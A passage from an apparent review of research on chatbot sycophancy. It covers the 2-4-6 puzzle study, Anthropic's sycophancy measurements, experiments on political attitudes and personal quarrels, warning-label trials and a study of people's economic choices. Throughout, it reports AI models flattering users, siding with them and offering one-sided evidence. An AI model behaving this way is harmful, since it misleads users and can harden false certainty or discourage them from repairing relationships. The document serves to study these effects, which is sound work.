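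There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. First, a player chooses triples to find out a rule, while the default chatbot was running the game and chose triples for someone else, so a tendency in the first role may not carry over to the second. Second, the model closest to the one Batista and Griffiths used doesn't seem to have this tendency. They used GPT-5.1-Chat, and its successor, GPT-5.2-Chat, was among the least confirming players in *FALSIFYBENCH*. However, GPT-5.2-Chat had a medium reasoning setting, and Batista and Griffiths do not give a setting for their model. The same model might search well when it reasons at length and fall back on easy examples when it replies quickly.

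An even simpler possibility is that the player's guess had little effect on the default chatbot's examples. After 2-4-6, the obvious next set of even numbers is 8-10-12, which is also the stock example in writing about Wason's puzzle. Many players start with a guess like "even numbers increasing by two", so a chatbot that gave the most familiar triple would confirm their guess by coincidence. The players would be just as misled, but because the chatbot's examples lacked variety.

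An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the chatbot the same 2-4-6 opening with different guesses, such as "increasing by two" and "all less than ten", and see whether its next triple changes. If the triple stays the same, the chatbot is using stock examples. If it changes, they could attribute the same guess to the user in some conversations and to an absent third person in others. A chatbot that flatters should offer confirming examples more often when the guess is the user's, while one that habitually searches for confirming examples should offer them equally often in both cases.

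### How sycophantic are current chatbots?

Developers now train against sycophancy directly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 documentation for GPT-5, which describes a training reward aimed at reducing it. The experiment with questions and claims showed signs of progress, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both much less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o.

In the largest of these studies of real use, Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and used an automatic classifier to find about 38,000 in which people wanted personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. Another classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships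 and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

Pushback from users seems to be part of the reason. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9 percent of the others. People pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude also heard only one side of the story. Anthropic used these patterns to create training material for Claude Opus 4.7. In the stress test with flattering histories, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The researchers note that other things changed between the two models, so they can't say how much the new material contributed.

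These are a company's measurements of its own product, and another Claude model did the grading. The 9 percent figure also depends heavily on what people asked about. It describes ordinary requests for advice, mostly about health, work, relationships or money, so it gives little idea of what Claude does when someone asks it to support a mistaken theory.

Tests that present the model with a specific claim give much higher figures for some models. Shapira and colleagues measured how often a model switched to an answer the user suggested. Claude Opus 5 switched 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78 percent. But on half of those questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the user was suggesting the right one, so a good model should sometimes switch.

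When a suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 switched only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5, so it was not simply better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less responsive to trustworthy sources as well as to users. A model can therefore score low on sycophancy because it resists suggestions in general.

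Scores based on changed answers also mix the force of the user's claim with the model's initial confidence, a weakness that *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tries to correct. Suppose two models each choose between two answers, and a user's claim cuts each model's odds on the right answer to a quarter of what they were. A model that starts 95 percent sure will end up about 83 percent sure and keep its answer. One that starts 55 percent sure will fall to about 23 percent and switch. A count of changed answers would make the first model look immune, though the claim cut both models' odds by the same factor.

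Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measure agreement with false statements, approval of what users did in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question their framing of a problem. A chatbot can do well on one of these and badly on another, so it is impossible to put Anthropic's 9 percent, Wang's 63.7 percent and Sonnet 5's 78 percent on a single scale or read a trend from them.

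None of these measures records which examples a model selects. A chatbot that, like the commuter's friend, reported only buses that really were late could get a perfect score on a test of factual agreement.

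## Experiments on attitudes, moral judgment and warnings

Several research teams have tested whether a flattering chatbot hardens people's views on politics and their own quarrels, which they care about more than a number puzzle. The results are easy to misread because the teams used different comparison groups. If people who talk to a flattering chatbot end up more certain than people who talk to a critical one, flattery may have raised confidence, criticism may have lowered it, or both.

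### Talking about gun control

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. One version of the chatbot was instructed to affirm the person's view, another was instructed to question it, and a third had no instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

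*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher than in the control group, which discussed dogs and cats. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Without a control group, the researchers would have seen only a gap in extremity of about five points between the two chatbots, and could not have known that nearly half of it came from the questioning one.

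These are small shifts from one short conversation. The second experiment extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 1,019 people and GPT-5. Across the three experiments, flattering chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People who talked to a flattering chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A few messages about politics contain little evidence of either trait, so this change seems to come more from praise than from reasoning.

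### One-sided facts or validation

The third experiment matters most for the Princeton argument, which is about selected evidence, not praise. In most conversations, a flattering chatbot both offers supporting facts and praises the user, so an ordinary comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Rathje and colleagues split the flattering and disagreeable chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that did not. According to PsyPost, the versions without facts only validated or disagreed. The 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini.

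When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the flattering one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the critical one. Iyer reports no difference between the two groups when the chatbots gave no facts. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This finding is the best support so far for the Princeton claim outside the number puzzle. It is consistent with the puzzle results, in which players stayed more confident with the chatbot that selected confirming triples than with the one told to validate them. It also means that a developer who trained a chatbot to stop gushing would make it less pleasant to use, but might not much change its influence on political opinion.

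This support is limited. The experiment compared a chatbot that gave facts for the user's side with one that gave facts against it, so the gap again combines a push in each direction. Facts persuade people in both directions, which is a more familiar idea than the Princeton mechanism, where a user goes wrong because she mistakes selected examples for a fair sample. The versions without facts showed no difference, but this doesn't prove that validation has no effect. If the groups were of equal size, each had fewer than 300 people, and an effect of one or two points could easily have gone undetected.

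A later experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), examined attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank candidates by preference and on which many people have no settled view. Participants received information for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant of the information had a strong effect on their attitudes, and the flattery had a smaller but statistically significant effect of its own.

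Participants in that experiment saw a randomly chosen side of the argument. The slant therefore did not depend on anything they had said, and the result is about the effect of biased information in general, not of a chatbot that adapts to its user. Both the slant and the tone had less effect on people who already knew about ranked-choice voting. The slant had more effect on people who tend to think of machines as accurate and impartial.

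### Chatbots without special instructions

Iyer reports that GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of people's attitudes, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to behave like the flattering version. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the default chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm.

The topic may explain the difference. Batista and Griffiths mention that developers are cautious about politics. If that caution leads an ordinary chatbot to give both sides of the gun debate, it will not supply the one-sided facts that seem to cause the harm. The comparison groups also differ. The Princeton team's pre-registered tests compared the default chatbot with one that contradicted the player, which makes for a large gap. Rathje's team compared theirs with small talk about pets, so the gap reflects only the chatbot's own effect.

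A more recent study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), used a newer model and a milder alternative to flattery. In it, 200 people discussed three proposals with GPT-5.4-mini: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of the model. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and to change its position only for new evidence or a good reason. The "soft" version was supportive but could still raise concerns. The "hard" version put agreement ahead of accuracy, and the baseline had no instructions about style.

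The researchers first checked how the four versions behaved. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the chatbot to accept a wrong answer.

| Version | Still correct after pressure | Discussions in which the person's opinion rating changed | Discussions in which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Soft | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
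| Hard | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

Although the chatbots differed greatly, participants responded to them in much the same way. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37 percent of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions (p = .671). Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the size of the change did not differ significantly between versions either (p = .298).

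The only sign of an effect on confidence came from the objective version, which had about five times the baseline's odds of leaving someone less confident than before. The overall test for differences in how often confidence fell narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested (p = .056). Confidence also fell more often with the hard version than with the baseline, which would be unexpected if flattery protects people from doubt.

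With about 50 people per version, this study could have missed an effect of the size Rathje's team found, because a rise of four points on a 100-point scale is about 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Its results therefore do not contradict the earlier ones, but they make it less likely that flattery has a large effect on opinions about public policy, at least over conversations that averaged fewer than four exchanges.

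The general rise in confidence was almost ten points on a hundred-point scale, more than the flattering chatbot added in the gun control experiment. Its cause is unclear because every participant in the study used a chatbot. All four versions may have made people surer, or people may become surer of an opinion whenever they spend a few minutes putting it into words. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a trial that includes a group that did not chat.

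Participants noticed the difference in manner. They rated the objective version as less respectful than the other three (3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the hard version) and found it less satisfying. They also trusted it less than the baseline. But they did not rate the two flattering versions significantly above the baseline, which was already agreeable. On three sets of two-option questions, the baseline had sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 percent of the time.

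### How often models side with the user

An ordinary chatbot usually has only the user's account of a personal quarrel, and it may be more likely to agree than on a political question, where it can present two well-known sides. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. The human replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice came from newspaper-style columnists and top-voted Reddit comments.

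The study's best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* put it as "49 percent more likely". That wording implies a relative increase, so if humans affirmed 39 of every 100 actions, the models would affirm 58.

The 49 percent figure is in percentage points. The results section gives the gap on advice questions as 48 percent, and the accompanying chart labels each model with its difference from a human rate of 39 percent. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), humans endorsed the user's action in 39.1 percent of replies that took a clear stand, while the 11 models did so in 77 to 94 percent, or 87 percent on average. The models were therefore more than twice as likely as humans to approve, which is a larger gap than the usual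 reading of "49 percent" suggests.

But those rates leave out every reply that took no explicit stand, which was 68 percent of the human replies and between 57 and 86 percent of each model's. The rates can be recalculated from the preprint's counts with all replies included. On average, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 25 percent of replies, compared with 12 percent for humans, and explicitly withheld approval in only 3 percent, compared with 19 percent for humans. Much of the difference therefore comes from how rarely the models told users they were wrong. Reddit commenters have a reputation for bluntness, so a comparison with friends or colleagues might have shown a smaller difference.

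Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. The models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time, about as often as would be expected from a coin flip. Comparing these verdicts with the ones the models give when the other person tells the story would help distinguish flattery from poor judgment.

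Naveed and Fain ran a test of that kind on GPT-5.4-mini, using 1,591 disputes, each written once from each side. The model cleared both people in 25 percent of the disputes without special instructions, 19 percent with the objective version and 63 percent with the hard version. Sometimes neither person is to blame, so the right figure is not zero, but the rise to 63 percent can only come from the instructions to agree.

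The models in the *Science* study, which included GPT-4o, an early GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were current in the spring and summer of 2025. All three have had several successors, so the exact rates are out of date.

### Quarrels with friends and family

Cheng and colleagues then tested how approval affects people in three pre-registered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a single reply, either flattering or critical. The flattering reply was a real GPT-4o response defending the person. The critical reply followed the community's arguments in the same style. In the third, participants chatted with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives.

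Afterward, participants used seven-point scales to rate how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, make things better or change their behavior. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group scored than the criticized group.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
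| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are much larger than those on political attitudes. They also appeared in participants' messages to the other person, in which 75 percent of the criticized participants apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of the flattered ones. In both parts of the work, however, the effect shrank as the setting became more realistic. In the live chats, the flattered group's willingness to repair was about 10 percent lower than the criticized group's, though the reported figures imply that it was still somewhat above the middle of the scale.

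In the live chats, the comparison group talked to a critical chatbot that was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", while staying polite. Participants gave their ratings only after the chat, so the experiment can't show whether flattery made people feel more in the right, criticism made them feel more in the wrong, or both. In the gun control experiment, the critical chatbot accounted for almost half of the gap in extremity.

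The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline and say that participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Someone who describes a quarrel and gets no objection may well assume that there is none. A group that did not discuss the conflict with anyone would have avoided this problem.

The flattering chatbot was fairly realistic, which supports the experiment's design. When the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the flattering chatbot's than to the critical one's. The experiment is therefore informative about what would happen if people took their quarrels to a firm critic instead of an ordinary chatbot of 2025, but less informative about what would happen if they talked to no chatbot at all.

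It is also hard to say who was mistaken. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so participants who felt more in the right moved away from that verdict. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party, so someone who became surer that they did nothing wrong may have been correct. The live experiment shows that people's moral confidence depends on which chatbot they talk to, which is troubling, but it does not show that the flattered group's confidence was false.

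Selection may have played a part here too. The flattering chatbot mentioned how the other person might see things in fewer than a tenth of its messages, while the critical one did so much more often. This resembles the commuter's friend, whose reports are true but all come from the same side. But the chatbots also differed in their verdicts, and nobody has yet run the equivalent of Rathje's third experiment on personal conflicts.

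Nearly all of these conversations lasted minutes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes five pre-registered studies with 3,075 people, including one that ran for three weeks. Sycophantic chatbots immediately gave users emotional support and, over time, changed how users approached their closest relationships.

### Mistaking a flatterer for a fair judge

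Real users seem inclined to trust a flattering chatbot, as the Princeton proof assumes. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the *Science* study's live chats, participants who talked to the flattering chatbot trusted it 8 to 9 percent more than the other group trusted the critical one, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. In open-ended written comments, 7 percent of the flattered group called their chatbot objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8 percent in the other group.

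Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective. The proof would lead us to expect this, since a user who doubts the source should give its examples less weight. But the researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, so some may have called it objective because its reply had already convinced them.

Telling people that an adviser was an AI did not protect them from its flattery. In the second imagined-dispute experiment, half of the participants believed that a person had written the reply. They rated it as better and more trustworthy than the other half did, but flattery affected both groups about equally. People can evidently distrust AI in general without allowing for what a particular chatbot leaves out.

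### Warning labels

A warning that the chatbot flatters its users should come closer to what the proof requires. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who suspected flattery were almost safe from false certainty. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning also protects real people.

All 2,610 participants talked to the flattering version of GPT-4o, using the live-chat procedure from the *Science* study. The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. The comparison group saw no banner. A second group saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last group saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

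The table gives the effects compared with no banner, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Negative numbers mean lower ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Outcome | "This is AI" | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its competence | under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
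| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the flattery warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The first claim is clear, though the changes were small. The second is less certain than the paper's title suggests. With the harm warning, perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right fell by 0.09. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size.

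The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest improvement worth caring about, and that a label had failed if its 95 percent confidence interval ruled out an improvement that large. By this rule, the harm warning and the plain AI label failed on willingness to repair. It is still open whether either flattery warning makes people feel less in the right, because the intervals allowed for reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20.

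Even on the most hopeful reading, however, the harm warning leaves most of the influence in place. In the live chats of the *Science* study, the flattered group felt more in the right than the criticized group by about 0.64 standard deviations, a figure inferred from the confidence interval. The best estimate of the warning's effect is a seventh of that, and the upper limit of 0.20 is under a third. Simulated users who suspected flattery gained far more protection than the warning gave.

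Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Flattery may work through feelings, and the labels did not change how much people felt understood and cared for. People may also accept that flattery sways others without thinking that it sways them. Or a label may make people think they now understand the chatbot, which can lead them to rely on it more.

The explanation based on feelings fits poorly with Rathje's third experiment, where validation without facts did not measurably affect political attitudes. It could still be right about quarrels, since "you did nothing wrong" is a judgment of the user, unlike an argument about gun control. The label might also have affected trust ratings superficially, if people who had just read that a chatbot flatters its users felt obliged to rate it lower.

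Another possible explanation, from Enke's experiment with the hidden numbers, is that people can know a source is selective and still not think about what it leaves out. A banner saying that the chatbot may agree too readily doesn't identify what is missing, which in a quarrel is mostly the other person's side. A label with the question "What would the other person say about this?" might work better, as Enke's on-screen reminder did, but this trial didn't test one.

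The evidence on political conversations is more limited. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, found that warning labels do not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

### Laws that rely on disclosure

Legislators have started turning to labels as a remedy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, which would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. They say recent proposals on the social use of AI focus on a simple statement that the chatbot is an AI.

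That label had no measurable effect in their trial. This is unsurprising, because participants had signed up to chat with an AI and already knew it was one. The label may still serve another purpose, such as preventing a lonely teenager from believing that a companion chatbot is a person. The trial did not test that, and its participants were recruited on Prolific and mostly aged 25 to 44, whereas the New York bill is meant to protect minors.

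If a law required the more explicit warning, people would probably trust flattering chatbots slightly less and be slightly less eager to return to them. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such a law would give a false sense of protection, and they recommend changing the chatbots instead. A chatbot could, for example, present several people's perspectives, or ask the user questions about the conflict before taking a side.

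## An experiment in which sycophantic advice moderated people's choices

Most of the experiments on attitudes and quarrels recorded what people said about their own views, but John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded people's choices. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they had 1,510 American adults make a series of decisions, usually with a few dollars at stake, and discuss some of them with a chatbot first. Although the chatbot favored whatever the person was already inclined to do, people who talked to it made more moderate choices than people who talked to nobody.

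### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann adapted 30 tasks assembled for a 2025 study by Enke and colleagues; Enke also ran the hidden-numbers experiment. Using an existing set kept them from picking tasks likely to produce a particular result. Seven tasks, such as working out the tax on an income of $50,000, had a right answer. Answers to the others depended at least partly on what the person wanted or expected, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and stocks, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, or whether to cooperate with a stranger.

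Each participant did ten tasks in random order. Three came with no chat, three with an ordinary chatbot and three with a more sycophantic one, and the condition for the tenth was chosen at random. This gave about 5,000 decisions in each condition. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, both of which OpenAI has since replaced.

### One task from start to finish

One task is the dictator game, a standard test of generosity. A participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a randomly chosen stranger in the study. The researchers double whatever she sends, but there is a 10 percent chance that the doubled money disappears. She answers two questions to show that she understands the rules, then says whether she is leaning toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".

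If she gets a chatbot, a prewritten first message explains the game and states her leaning. She can edit the message, though participants did so only 14 percent of the time. The chatbot has no information about the task except what she tells it. Its hidden instructions are to keep the conversation friendly and reply in about two sentences. The more sycophantic version has one extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

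Suppose she leans toward sending a lot. The chatbot can support her by pointing out that her money will be worth twice as much to the stranger, or it can mention the risk that she will lose the money. After two and a half to four minutes, she sets a slider between $0 and $3. She then rates how certain she is that her best choice lies within ten cents of that amount, and that it lies on her side of $1.50. She also guesses what other people did. At the end of the study, the researchers pick one of her ten tasks at random and carry out her decision.

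### What "polarization" means here

In this experiment, polarization is the gap in average final choices between people who leaned toward generosity and the rest. Suppose that without a chat, the first group sends $2.00 on average and the second sends $0.80, a gap of $1.20. If the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $0.90, the gap is $1.00, so the chat has depolarized choices by 20 cents.

To combine dollars with percentages and hours of horse training, Conlon and Schwardmann divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices in that task among people who had no chat. They then estimated

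change in polarization = β₁ − β₂

where β₁ is the chat's effect on the average choice of people who leaned "up" (toward sending more, for example) and β₂ is its effect on people who leaned "down". A flatterer who pushed everyone further along would make β₁ positive and β₂ negative, so the result would be above zero.

### What happened to people's choices

The researchers first checked that the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. They listed 201 arguments, each favoring one side of a task, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, mark which ones came up in each conversation. The chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. On average, 62 percent of its arguments supported the user's side. Four research assistants checked a sample of 160 conversations and agreed with Claude's markings 79 percent of the time, more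 often than they agreed with one another.

Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 smaller, a drop of roughly a fifth. People who leaned up came down by 0.11, and people who leaned down went up by 0.10.

The more sycophantic chatbot was 58.7 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that suited the user, and 77 percent of its arguments did. The extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the moderation, but it didn't widen the gap between people's choices. That gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .34).

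Three tasks with only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or betraying them, somewhat inflate the figure of 0.22. Someone who leans toward cooperating can't cooperate more strongly after a chat, so the chat can only reverse the choice or leave it unchanged. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty in place of their choices in these three tasks, the ordinary chatbot's effect fell to about 0.13.

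The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of them the change was significant by a lenient standard (p below .10). It widened significantly only in the coffee task. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in each direction.

The evidence for depolarization is less clear in moral decisions. The estimate for moral tasks was 0.07, compared with 0.16 for non-moral tasks, and on its own it was not significantly different from zero. Conlon and Schwardmann write that depolarization occurred in both kinds of task, because the difference between them was not significant. The moral tasks are also the ones most like the quarrels in which flattery made people feel more in the right.

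In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others received no advice. The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 percent. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

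Polarization could still have occurred, because an average stays the same if flattery makes generous people more generous and the others less so. The experiment does show how much a chatbot can adjust its advice to its user. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly what it would donate, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

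### What researchers had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result. They recruited the researchers through the mailing lists of three academic societies, for experimental economics, decision-making and human-computer interaction. Of the researchers, 84.7 percent expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. A similar share, 82.3 percent, expected it to polarize choices if it was sycophantic, and this share varied little between economists and computer scientists or between junior and senior researchers.

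The 110 of them who went on to forecast individual tasks expected polarization to rise only slightly, by 0.08 standard deviations on average, but the comparable result was a fall of 0.13.

About one in ten researchers expected a more sycophantic chatbot to make people more moderate. The chatbot moderated people's choices overall, but its sycophancy weakened this effect. Only six of the 249 researchers predicted both results.

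### How a flatterer can moderate

Even a chatbot that sides with the user can supply information the user has missed. In the tax task, one person may lean toward a larger share of earnings and another toward a smaller one, but the right answer for both is $10,500. A chatbot that calculates this correctly will bring their answers closer together, even if it warmly praises their instincts.

Something similar can happen where there is no right answer. A person who leans toward keeping her money has probably already thought of the reasons for keeping it, so hearing them again should not move her much. A reason for giving may be new to her, so the 38 percent of arguments that went against the user could have had more influence than the 62 percent in favor.

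Conlon and Schwardmann print two conversations that show the difference between the chatbots. Both participants were playing a game in which three people can each put up to $3 into a shared fund, which the researchers multiply by 1.2 and divide equally. Both leaned toward contributing little. The ordinary chatbot told the first participant that each dollar would return only 40 cents to them but that the group would gain. It suggested contributing 40 to 50 percent as a compromise, and the participant put in $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot told the second to trust their instincts and protect their own interests, and they put in nothing. Two conversations are weak evidence, but the full set is consistent with them. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's agreement or flattery did, much as one-sided facts mattered more than validation in the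 experiment on political attitudes.

Extra thinking time cannot fully explain the moderation. People who chatted spent about three minutes longer on the decision, but conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot lasted just as long and had almost no effect on the gap. People also did not seem to be rebelling against obvious flattery, since more flattery would then have produced more moderation. Chatting might have confused people and narrowed the gap by making their choices more random, but their answers improved in the tasks with right answers.

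### Certainty when accuracy also rises

On the tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised their certainty by 0.14. These people had more reason to be sure because they were more accurate, so their added certainty was not false certainty in the Princeton sense. The table compares each chatbot with having no chat, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

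| Outcome, in standard deviations | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Size of error, tasks with a right answer | −0.12* | −0.04 |
| Certainty about the final answer, same tasks | +0.14* | +0.17* |
| Certainty about the final choice, all other tasks | +0.12* | +0.19* |
| Gap between the two sides' confidence that the best choice was "up" | −0.05 | +0.12* |

One number measures the size of errors and the other measures a feeling, so the similarity of 0.12 and 0.14 doesn't mean that certainty rose by the right amount. To find out whether it did, the researchers would need to compare how sure people said they were with how often they were right.

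The more sycophantic chatbot comes closer to the Princeton pattern. It made people at least as certain as the ordinary one did, without clearly improving their accuracy. It also made them more confident that the best choice lay in the direction they had first favored, though their actual choices did not become more extreme. But the evidence on accuracy is weak. Without the adjustments, this chatbot significantly reduced errors, by 0.10, and the two chatbots' effects on accuracy did not differ significantly by the usual standard in either analysis.

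For the 23 tasks without a clear right answer, Conlon and Schwardmann take the rise in certainty as a sign that people made better decisions. That is hard to accept, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further while offering fewer counterarguments. People can become more certain because they have learned something or merely because they were told they were right. More moderate choices don't prove improvement either, since someone who wanted to send a stranger $3 and sends $2 after a chat has not necessarily chosen better.

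### Why the Princeton result was different

In the number puzzle, players with the default chatbot seldom found the rule and became slightly more confident. The two experiments differ in what the chatbot could do, what the user already knew and what the researchers compared, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other.

Batista and Griffiths' chatbot could influence players only through its choice of numbers. It was not meant to explain the puzzle, argue for other rules or check the player's reasoning. The chatbots in the decision tasks could do sums, point out risks and suggest compromises, so a conversation could contain both flattery and useful information.

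The number-puzzle players also depended on the chatbot for all their evidence after 2-4-6, whereas participants in the dictator game had read the full rules before the chat began. The chatbot could draw their attention to some rules and away from others, but it couldn't hide any. Selective evidence should do the most damage when users have no other source. Someone asking about an unfamiliar illness is closer to that position than someone deciding how to divide $3.

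The studies also measured outcomes differently. In the decision tasks, a shift of 20 cents counted as movement, while the discovery rate counted only players who found the rule, not those who got closer to it. The confidence ratings are not equivalent either, because people in the decision tasks rated their final choice, which might be the opposite of their first leaning.

The comparison groups probably matter most. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compared one with chatbots that showed random numbers or counterexamples. An ordinary chatbot can easily be better than nothing and worse than an impartial adviser. The decision experiment provides some evidence for this, because its chatbots moderated people's choices more when their advice was less sycophantic. But it didn't test an impartial chatbot, and the number puzzle had no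 group that went without further examples.

### Are other chatbots worse, and do people want them to be?

Chatbots on the market could still be harmful if they were more sycophantic than the ordinary one in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about 65 percent were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction.

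The researchers found no clear trend over time. Among models released since 2024, sycophancy rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance (p = .136). At that rate, models would need about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more flattering chatbot. The comparison ends in the spring of 2026, so it leaves out the current generation of models. It also covers only first replies, so it can't show whether a model gives in when a user pushes back.

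The experiment found no sign of customer demand that might lead companies to make their chatbots more flattering. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The choice of model mattered more, as people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

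That seems to conflict with experiments in which people preferred flattering chatbots. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language article, describes one by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem that mattered to them. They enjoyed a validating chatbot more than one that challenged them and were keener to use it again, but those who were challenged felt they had learned more. An unmodified chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one.

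The two findings are compatible if people like validation up to a point and ordinary chatbots already provide about that much. Hall and Hart's participants preferred validation to being challenged, while Conlon and Schwardmann's preferred the ordinary amount of validation to slightly more. The subject may also matter, since few people want comfort when they ask for help with something like a tax calculation.

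### Short chats and weak opinions

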